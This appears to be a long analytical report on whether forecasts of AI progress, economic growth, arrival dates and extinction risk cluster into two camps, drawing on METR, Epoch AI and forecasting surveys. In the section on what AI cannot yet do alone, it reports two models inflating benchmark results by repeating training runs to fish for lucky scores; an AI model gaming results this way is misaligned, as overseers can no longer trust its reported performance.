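
The main argument for two clusters in growth outcomes begins with AI research. Companies already use AI to build better AI, which could then do more of the research, so progress might accelerate. But researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each improvement usually takes more work than the last.

Which effect wins depends on a number that researchers call r. Suppose that AI does all the research, that the stock of chips stays fixed, and that we measure the AI's software by how much research it can do on those chips. Then r is how many times this capability doubles each time the total research ever done on the software doubles. If r is 0.7, each doubling of capability takes 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7, times as much research as the one before. The AI now works twice as fast, so the doubling takes half of 2.7, or about 1.35, times as long. In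 general,

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. Progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

Suppose the first doubling of capability takes a year. With an r of 0.7, the next three take about 1.3, 1.8 and 2.4 years, so capability has doubled three times after 4.2 years and four times after 6.6. With an r of 1.4, each doubling takes 82% as long as the one before, so the total time, 1 + 0.82 + 0.67 and so on, never exceeds 5.6 years. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would fit within that time, but in reality something would stop the process first, such as the physical limits of the chips.

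A forecaster's predictions can form two clusters even if her uncertainty about r is smooth. Suppose her beliefs about r follow a single bell curve centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Over ten years, she should expect a 50% chance of fewer than ten doublings, an 18% chance of 10 to 20, a 4% chance of a larger but still finite number, and a 28% chance that capability reaches whatever limit exists. The outcomes therefore cluster below ten doublings and at the limit.

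How far apart the two clusters are depends heavily on where the limit lies. If it came after only 12 doublings, the second cluster would sit right beside the first, with no gap between them. And if r falls from above 1 to below 1 as good ideas run out, rather than staying constant, a burst of fast progress could end almost anywhere.

### Waiting for experiments

The calculation also assumes that research speeds up as much as the AI does, but a faster AI still has to wait for test results. O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that a faster team can write code and set up tests in hours instead of days, but still needs time on a computing cluster, electricity and clean data to find out which ideas work. Speeding up the labour then mostly leaves more experiments waiting for hardware.

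The next table shows the number of complete doublings in ten years, with and without such a bottleneck on the speed of progress.

| r | No speed limit | At most 10 times the starting pace | At most twice the starting pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 1.2 | endless | 37 | 16 |
| 1.4 | endless | 61 | 17 |

If compute limits progress to twice its starting pace, the results run from 5 to 17 without a break, and a forecaster who is unsure about r should expect one broad spread. If the limit is ten times the starting pace, there is a wide gap between 14 and 37. Someone who thinks bottlenecks make intermediate outcomes likely therefore has to argue that they limit progress early, not just that they exist.

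Even if many outcomes fall between the two clusters, those outcomes could still be far from mild. Seventeen doublings would multiply the research that a given set of chips can do by about 130,000.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Until recently, people argued about r with little data from AI companies. Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate.

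The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the data include models from other companies (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

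Even so, it surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In the most aggressive version of a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, the speed-up that METR's figures imply had less than a 4% chance.

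Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why a twofold speed-up means more than it seems to. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Capability depends on both software and training compute. Compute did not speed up, so software progress must have risen by more than the total, perhaps two to three times.
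2. Software progress in turn needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling progress without extra experiments takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra's guess for today is about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which is consistent with Cotra's estimate. This is only mild support, because self-reports can overstate gains and Cotra says her figure could be far off in either direction. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

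The same arithmetic can also support a sceptical view. On Cotra's figures, ten times as much labour has produced only two to three times as much software progress, so the scarcity of experiments and the difficulty of finding new ideas already offset most of the gain from extra labour.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers what was learned about each stage of the feedback loop. He works at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He was most impressed by how much extra research labour came from a modest rise in test scores, about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. His view changed much less on whether labour can replace experiments. The speed-up is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in compute, but not against the view he finds more plausible, that compute will cap progress at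 several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way". He is unsure which of the table's last two columns is closer to the truth.

A rival explanation involves no feedback. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist set it out in November 2026 on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company began training models to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's rate did not change then, but it doubled in late 2025. Few people credit AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, so perhaps Anthropic made the same one-off improvement a year later.

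METR partly allows for this, since it accepts that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It disagrees about what has kept the pace up since then, but its reasons are redacted. If the cause was a one-off improvement, progress in 2027 should continue at its new speed, whereas strong feedback should make it faster still.

### What AI still can't do alone

The formula for r assumes that AI does all the research, but in 2026 it did not. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training.

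Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tested something close to this. It gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a new training technique (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The target was a recently published human method that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its own mistakes. Sol's best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjusting for its slower training, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable's technique did not improve performance.

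Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable's notes describe this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models with prior knowledge of the human method did better but still could not match it, so models had trouble carrying out good ideas as well as coming up with them. Owen and Bye nevertheless call recent progress exceptionally fast and think models would have scored far worse a year earlier.

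The newsletter article *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. It also warns that the usual tests cover narrow tasks with checkable answers, while real research can be much more open-ended.

METR's own tests show the same unevenness. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the time horizon doubled every four months in METR's original data, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design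 new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Epoch AI had also found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies can train models on them automatically.

These results are compatible with METR's finding at Anthropic. People choose the problems and judge the results, AI does a growing share of the work in between, and research goes perhaps twice as fast. This is already a middle outcome, but nobody knows whether it will last months or decades. If AI's judgement improves as quickly as its programming has, people will soon stop being the bottleneck, and what happens next will depend on r.

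The 2026 evidence therefore makes a runaway more likely than it seemed a year ago, but it doesn't measure r. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, warn that the data and assumptions behind the debate are weaker than most people realise, and they think experiments would help most. For example, one could give similar research teams different amounts of compute and compare their progress.

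### From better software to a richer economy

Even runaway progress in software would not automatically produce 15% growth. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread only as fast as people and organisations change, and more slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

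This argument is stronger for the economy than for AI research. A hospital has to satisfy regulators and retrain its staff before it can use a new system, while an AI company can use its own model the day it finishes training. Outcomes for AI capability could therefore fall into two clusters while outcomes for economic growth form only one.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives a rough idea of how partial automation would affect growth. Under this rule, the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the gain from speeding up the rest. Suppose AI takes over 70% of the economy's work at almost no cost, and people move to the other 30%, where output has to grow in proportion. Total output can then rise by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. Spread over 20 years and combined with ordinary growth of 2%, this comes to 8.3% a year.

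| Share of work automated over 20 years | Output multiplied by | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2% |
| 50% | 2 | 5.6% |
| 70% | 3.3 | 8.3% |
| 80% | 5 | 10.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 14.4% |

Growth would be 8%, the figure that Murray says nobody should expect, if automation reached about 70% in 20 years. People who expect AI to remain uneven, brilliant at some work and useless at other work, have reason to find this plausible. Jack Clark of Anthropic similarly writes in his newsletter, Import AI, that he expects major changes, such as new firms that move faster and need fewer people, even if AI keeps improving at engineering but never becomes much good at original research.

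The table also supports the other side. Going from no automation to 50% adds 3.6 points of growth, while going from 50% to 90% adds almost nine. If the last tasks are automated soon after the first, perhaps because one general system learns them all, the economy would pass through the middle rows quickly. That depends mainly on whether the remaining 30% of work is hard to automate for many separate reasons or for one. Nursing, plumbing and courtroom advocacy seem to need different advances, whereas most office work may need the same one.

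### Dates: a cliff or a gap?

The probability distribution for economic growth can have a different shape from the one for transformative AI's arrival date, even when the arrival date determines growth. Suppose the economy grows at 2% a year until transformative AI arrives and at 15% afterward. If AI arrives after ten years, growth over 20 years averages 8.3%. A forecaster who thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 20 years should expect 20-year averages to be spread fairly evenly from 2% to 15%. The distribution for the long-run average, which a treasury might use for planning, therefore has no gap, even though the distribution for any single year has peaks at 2% and 15%.

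Some people expect a gap in the possible arrival dates of transformative AI. In *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025), Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours points out that recent progress has relied on very rapid growth in computing power and in the number of AI researchers. This growth will probably become hard to sustain around 2030, because the largest training runs would need too much money, electricity and chip production. He therefore expects AI either to become transformative by about then or to improve much more slowly afterwards.

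An invented example shows how this affects a forecast. Suppose the compute used for the largest models grows fourfold a year until the end of 2030 and 1.4-fold a year after that. A forecaster thinks transformative AI will need between 1 and 65,000 times today's compute. That range spans eight fourfold increases, and she gives each a 12.5% chance of being the one that reaches the required amount.

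Companies take four of the steps by the end of 2030, one a year, so she gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by then. Each later step takes about four years, so the chance drops to 3% a year and stays there until 2047. Her mean arrival date is early 2034, although she gives only a 3% chance that it arrives that year.

But the probability in this distribution drops sharply and never rises again. She considers 2034 exactly as likely as 2045. The slowdown argument supports "soon, or else probably much later", since her mean date if AI misses 2030 is 2039, but it gives no reason to expect a second peak. A second peak would require something that makes a later period more promising than the years just before it, such as a new kind of chip expected in the 2040s. Uncertainty about when the slowdown starts would also make the drop more gradual.

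The timing of the slowdown is uncertain. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. More revenue pays for more compute, so money may run short later than he once expected, but power stations and chip factories still take years to build.

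AI-driven research could also weaken the link between dates and compute. If r is well above 1, software can keep improving after chip supply levels off. However, Davidson notes that some new algorithms may only work, or only be discoverable, at larger scales of training. In that case, a slowdown in compute would slow software too.

Others expect the matter to be settled before the slowdown begins. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's response to METR, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Their forecasts give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and whether anyone does is partly a political question.

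Forecasts can also seem to form two clusters because people are dating different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that could outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines. A chart of both sets of answers might appear to show an early camp and a late camp, although both sets came from the same survey.

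### Is the future either wonderful or worthless?

People most often assume two clusters when they consider the value of the long-run future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave one reason in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), arguing that humanity is unlikely to stay near its present condition over a long enough period. The chance that it has died out can only rise with time, and so can the chance that it has at some point moved far beyond today's technology and way of life. Anyone who thinks the second outcome would be very good would therefore expect one cluster of worthless futures and another of excellent ones.

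In a story common on LessWrong, AI makes the division between outcomes sharper. The blogger Lovre gives an admittedly simplified version in *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction*. Somebody builds an enormously powerful AI. If people have already worked out how to make its goals safe, the result is close to utopia, and if they haven't, everyone dies. In this story, the distribution of future value has a peak near 0%, a peak near 100% and very little between them.

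Lovre expects a future more like the present, in which many groups compromise and nobody gets everything they want. He thinks extinction is less likely for three reasons. AI will become powerful gradually, so weaker systems will have changed the world, and probably made it more resilient, before any system could take control. Abilities will stay uneven, so a system might be superhuman at mathematics but not in other ways. And people will find it easier to trade with AI systems than in the story. He also thinks utopia is less likely, because even if AI turns out to be easy to control, people probably won't use it to pursue the most ambitious moral goals.

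Lovre calls his list "quick and dirty", and it contains more opinion than evidence. METR's findings count somewhat against the gradual build-up he expects, while the failures in Epoch AI's test support his claim about uneven abilities.

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill question the upper peak for a different reason in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay for Forethought. They think the best futures are a narrow target. A civilisation could be rich, peaceful and free and still lose most of its potential value, for example by mistreating digital minds or using the resources of space badly. Value then behaves like a product of several factors, so one low factor makes the total low. A civilisation that gets 70% of the way on each of five factors achieves only 17% of what was possible.

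Whether a product of this kind has two clusters depends on whether the factors are correlated. Suppose each of the five factors is worth 95% if it goes well and 50% if it goes badly, with even odds. If a single cause decides all five, such as whether the first superintelligent AI has good values, the future is worth either 77% or 3% of the maximum. If the five are independent, each of those extremes has only a 3% chance, and the value has a 63% chance of being between 11% and 21%. Wigley and Raper relied on the same principle when they argued that the middle of the warming range was most likely. In the story Lovre rejects, one event decides everything, while in his own, many people and AI systems pull in different directions.

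Extinction is an exception, because it sets every other factor to zero. Anyone who gives it a substantial probability will have a distribution with a peak at zero, whatever they think about the other factors. Some futures might be worse than extinction, which would extend the scale below zero.

People also disagree about the scale for valuing outcomes. If 100% means the best possible use of every galaxy that people could ever reach, a happy civilisation that never leaves the solar system scores almost nothing and falls in the same cluster as extinction. If good lives for everyone on Earth already count as most of what matters, the same civilisation scores close to 100%. Two people who agree on how likely each outcome is could therefore draw different curves, one with a wide gap in the middle and one without.

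## Do forecasters' own numbers show two clusters?

Arguments about feedback and bottlenecks don't settle whether AI outcomes form two clusters. Another approach is to ask many forecasters for their probabilities, combine the answers and check whether the resulting distribution has two peaks. But some methods of combining the same forecasts can produce two peaks where others produce one.

### How combining forecasts creates or hides peaks

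Suppose one forecaster expects economic growth of about 2% a year and another expects about 15%. Each describes their uncertainty with a bell curve that has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If we average the probabilities they give to each outcome, the pooled distribution has peaks at 2% and 15%. If we use quantile averaging instead, we average their 10th percentiles, their 11th percentiles, and so on, which produces a single bell curve centred on 8.5%.

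| Growth, % a year | Expects 2% | Expects 15% | Pooled | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.1 | 13.1 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Median | 2.0 | 15.0 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 90th percentile | 3.9 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 10.4 |
| Chance of 7.5% to 9.5% | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 2 |

Both methods give a mean of 8.5%, but quantile averaging puts about a 50% chance on growth near that figure, even though both forecasters consider such growth almost impossible.

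Quantile averaging is nevertheless often the more accurate method. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proved that the two methods always give the same mean and that quantile averaging never gives a wider spread. In their tests on professional forecasts of American GDP growth and inflation, quantile averaging did better whether the pooled forecasts were too confident or not confident enough.

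If one thermometer in a room reads 18°C and another reads 22°C, the temperature is probably close to 20°C, and it would be odd to conclude that it must be either 18°C or 22°C. Much of the disagreement between forecasters is noise of this kind. Pooling treats that noise as real uncertainty about the world, so a pool of well-calibrated forecasts tends to be too wide, as Ranjan and Gneiting showed in 2010.

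Someone who expects 2% growth and someone who expects 15% probably hold rival theories of what AI does to an economy. If one theory is right, the other is badly wrong, and averaging their percentiles gives a forecast that fits neither. Professional forecasts of next year's GDP rarely differ by more than a few points, so their record offers little evidence about disagreements this large. Pooling suits rival theories better and, unlike averaging percentiles, lets a reader see whether there are two camps.

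### What economists and AI experts expect

The most detailed forecasts of AI's economic effects come from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. Even so, only 121 of the 4,866 invited experts ended up in the sample, and only two of the economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other famous names.

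Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
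- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today, but companies did not have to be using it widely. On average, economists gave the slow scenario 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. AI experts gave the rapid scenario 16.1%, and superforecasters 12.6%.

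Participants then forecast the economy, first overall and again assuming each scenario. The table gives the median forecasts for average annual growth in the late 2040s.

| Growth, % a year | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall | 10th to 90th percentile if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 to 7.0 |
| AI experts | 2.6 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 to 9.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 to 7.0 |

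So the typical economist thinks that even if machines surpass people at most tasks by 2030, growth twenty years later will be slower than America's average of about 4% between 1951 and 1973. No group's median forecast is close to 15%.

With these numbers, the method of choosing a central estimate hardly matters. Weighting the economists' three medians by their probabilities gives 2.6%. The middle scenario's median is 2.8%, the midpoint of the extremes is 2.75%, and the panel's overall median is 2.5%. The same methods gave answers between 3% and 8.5% for the invented set at the start of this report.

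The economists' most common written explanation for their low forecasts was that new technology takes decades to spread, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. Other economists pointed to an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. According to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a number of the economists doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Some of the participants with the highest forecasts expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs before 2030. Others in that group questioned whether American GDP would still be a useful measure, or whether the United States would still exist.

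### Why their scenarios merge into one peak

The economists' growth forecasts for the different scenarios are much too close together to produce two peaks. Even two equally likely scenarios produce two peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios, then split the variance of the pooled growth forecasts into variance between scenarios and variance within them. The difference between rapid progress and the rest accounted for only 5% of the variance for 2050. With a 14% chance of rapid progress, that implies the two average growth rates are about 1.4 points apart, while the standard deviations are 2.7 points in the rapid scenario and 2.0 in the other two combined.

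They also worked through a hypothetical case in which the scenarios are clearly separated. One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth with it and 2% without it. Another gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth with it and 2.4% without it. Both are fairly sure about growth within each scenario, so the difference between scenarios accounts for 89% of the variance. A panel would produce forecasts like these if its members believed that AI would either transform the economy or barely change it. The real panel's forecasts are very different.

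The economists' pooled distribution covers growth in the years up to 2030. Its percentiles, which could reveal two camps, support the same conclusion.

| Percentile | 10th | 25th | 50th | 75th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.7% | 1.6% | 2.5% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| If progress is rapid | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.4% | 4.7% | 6.4% |

In the overall forecast, half of the probability lies within about 0.9 points of the median, and the rest thins out on both sides. The rapid forecast has the same pattern with a longer upper tail. Both fit a single broad peak, although five percentiles are too few to rule out a small second one.

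The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve, not about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues found the opposite among economists. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16% of the variance in growth forecasts for 2030, while disagreement about which scenario was coming accounted for 0.3%. Most of the rest was each forecaster's own uncertainty. Someone who knew that AI progress would be rapid would therefore still know rather little about how much growth these economists expected.

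### What the survey could miss

Participants gave only their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each person's growth forecast. A bell curve has one peak, so the fit would erase a second peak in anyone's beliefs. The original answers provide a check. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 14% chance and expects growth of 15% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't, with the usual spread of 1.5 points in each case. Her 90th percentile should be about 14%. The economists' median answer for the 90th percentile in 2050 was 5%, so few of them can have held that view. But if she gave rapid progress only a 5% chance, all three of her answers would fall within the slow-growth range and wouldn't show the second peak.

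To split the variance, the researchers also had to drop people whose answers were inconsistent, including 7% of the economists and 22% of the AI experts for growth in 2030. Answers were inconsistent when a person's overall forecast was too narrow to fit their forecast under rapid progress. Some of these people probably expected outcomes to differ widely between scenarios, so dropping them could understate that difference.

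The researchers themselves raise two further doubts. The survey displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to those rates. The rapid scenario may also have been too mild to capture what some people in AI companies expect, since participants who foresaw something much more extreme had to count it as the rapid scenario.

The AI experts disagree with each other more than the economists do, which the medians do not show. If progress is rapid, a quarter of the AI experts expect growth of 3.1% or less in the late 2040s and a quarter expect 10% or more. Most of them would not give the median, 5.3%, as their own forecast.

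Forecasts of labor force participation are even more spread out. About 62% of American adults now have a job or are looking for one. With rapid AI progress, the median superforecaster expects 54.6% in 2050, but a quarter of superforecasters expect less than 36% and another quarter expect 60% or more. The economists' pooled forecast gives about a 14% chance that the share falls below 45%. The researchers' chart stops at 45% and puts all of that probability at its edge, so a reader could mistake a long tail for a second peak. Still, some forecasters clearly take seriously a future in which most adults have left the workforce, and that future differs in kind from one in which work continues much as before.

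### Newer answers from the same kinds of people

Most of these answers predate the advances of 2026. More recent forecasts come from LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its members, who include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work at AI companies, as well as superforecasters and members of the public.

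In February 2026, LEAP members answered a shorter version of the questions from Karger and colleagues. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original study. Growth forecasts changed less. Economists' median forecast for growth in the late 2040s was 3.0% overall and 4.0% if progress was rapid, each half a point higher than in the original study. AI experts' median growth forecast if progress was rapid was 6.0%. Some of the change may be because different people took part in the two surveys. LEAP's computer scientists had the most extreme expectations for work. A quarter of them thought that, with rapid progress, 30% of adults or fewer would be in the labour force by 2050.

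For LEAP's earliest scenario figures, panelists estimated what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but the institute's first report mistakenly presented their answers as probabilities. Someone who is certain that 30% of panelists will choose "rapid" and 70% will choose "moderate" should answer 30% for "rapid", even though she thinks it has no chance of being the most common choice. After readers pointed out the mistake, the institute revised the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

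In April and May 2026 the panel considered AI's overall impact, which is closer to the question of whether AI will transform the world or change it little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards, as a technology of the decade, are at level 7, electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. For AI's impact by 2040, experts on average gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, leaving 30% for lower levels.

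These probabilities form one cluster, with the most likely level, level 8, in the middle. Among the experts who answered both times, the share who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53% in nine months. If opinion were splitting between hype and transformation, that share should have fallen.

The scale may encourage this pattern. People tend to spread their probability across whatever options they see, as in the studies of partition dependence. The levels are also not equal steps. The gap between electricity and agriculture may be far greater than the one between credit cards and electricity, so a distribution with one peak on Silver's scale could have a different shape when measured in economic growth.

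The panel also seems to have been too cautious about the pace of progress. The experts' median forecast for the longest time horizon any AI would reach by the end of 2026, measured at an 80% success rate instead of 50%, was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel also answered months before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so its members may now expect more from AI.

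### Forecasts of dates have one peak and a long tail

The philosopher Toby Ord collected published AI timelines in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay for Forethought. In nearly all of them, the probability rises quickly to a peak within the next several years and then declines slowly over decades. For instance, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil all estimated in 2023 when AI could replace 99% of remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but their curves looked like stretched versions of one another and overlapped a good deal.

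Kokotajlo's more recent forecast, for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks, is a good illustration. His most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides the same forecast by American presidential terms:

| When it arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
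| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

The median lies in the most likely term, not in a gap. But an official who planned only for that term would be wrong almost two times out of three. Ord thinks most people would hear a median of "four years" as "between three and five years", which is far more precise than Kokotajlo intends. Ord's own forecast is broader still, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. It is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of science.

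A mean date is worse than a median for forecasts like these, because a few very late dates make the mean much later. If a forecaster gives some probability to "never", the mean date is undefined.

Ord argues that because so many informed people disagree, people should adopt a broad distribution themselves. He suggests that a mixture of the forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be a reasonable start. Pooling forecasts in this way could produce two peaks if the forecasters were far enough apart and sure enough of their dates, but those in his examples are not.

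Forecasts have since moved further apart. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, now gives roughly even odds that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. LEAP's experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AI has become better than nearly all professionals at non-physical work. If that happens, their median year is 2050, with a 25% chance that it happens before 2039 and a 25% chance that it happens after 2065. These answers imply a fairly steady chance of between 1% and 2% a year for four decades. Pooling the two groups' forecasts would produce a tall spike in the next few years, then a sharp drop to a long, low plateau with no second peak. Todd's argument about the limits of computing power also implies a sharp drop without a second peak.

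### Two camps on extinction

Forecasters have split most clearly over the chance that AI will kill everyone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spent months discussing threats to humanity and trying to change each other's minds. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2023) reports that the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%. The discussions did little to narrow this gap.

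*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller project in which eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI spent weeks looking for the sources of their disagreement. At the end, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. Neither group moved much towards the other. These are two clear clusters, but the organisers had recruited people because they disagreed, so the study can't show how common the views in between are.

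LEAP's May and June 2026 survey is the most recent large one, but it covers a less extreme event than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
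| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Superforecasters worry more than experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, while experts gave 62%. Superforecasters therefore don't expect AI to be harmless, and the gap in the 2022 tournament may reflect their doubt that a disaster would grow large enough to threaten everyone. Some LEAP members similarly argued that smaller disasters would prompt governments to act in time.

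The same panel also expects rapid progress to bring large benefits, including a ten-year increase in life expectancy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. So a scenario with a single peak in its GDP forecasts could still contain two very different outcomes for human welfare, one in which people live much longer and a less likely one in which hundreds of millions die.

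### Why averaging chances differs from averaging outcomes

Suppose someone thinks the sceptics and the concerned group are equally likely to be right. Averaging 0.12% and 20% gives her a chance of about 10%. That figure is legitimate, although almost nobody in either group believes it, which makes it look like the same mistake as expecting 8% growth.

Suppose 1,000 civilisations are in our position, and the true risk is 0.12% for half of them and 20% for the other half. About one civilisation in the first half is destroyed and about 100 in the second, or about 10% overall. The average risk predicts how often the catastrophe happens, not how much of a world it destroys. An average growth rate of 8%, by contrast, describes an outcome that might not occur in any of the 1,000.

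The same reasoning lets us average over scenarios. If rapid progress has a 20% chance, and the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 10% with rapid progress and 2% otherwise, the overall risk is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

This is only a rough figure. It combines medians from different surveys, and it treats moderate progress as no more dangerous than slow progress.

Some people object that an average gives too much weight to the pessimists. They adapt an argument from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, about why we see no alien civilisations. Estimates of how many exist multiply many uncertain factors, such as how often life begins. A few combinations of high values can make the average number large even when there is a good chance that we are alone, so the average can be a poor guide to whether other civilisations exist.

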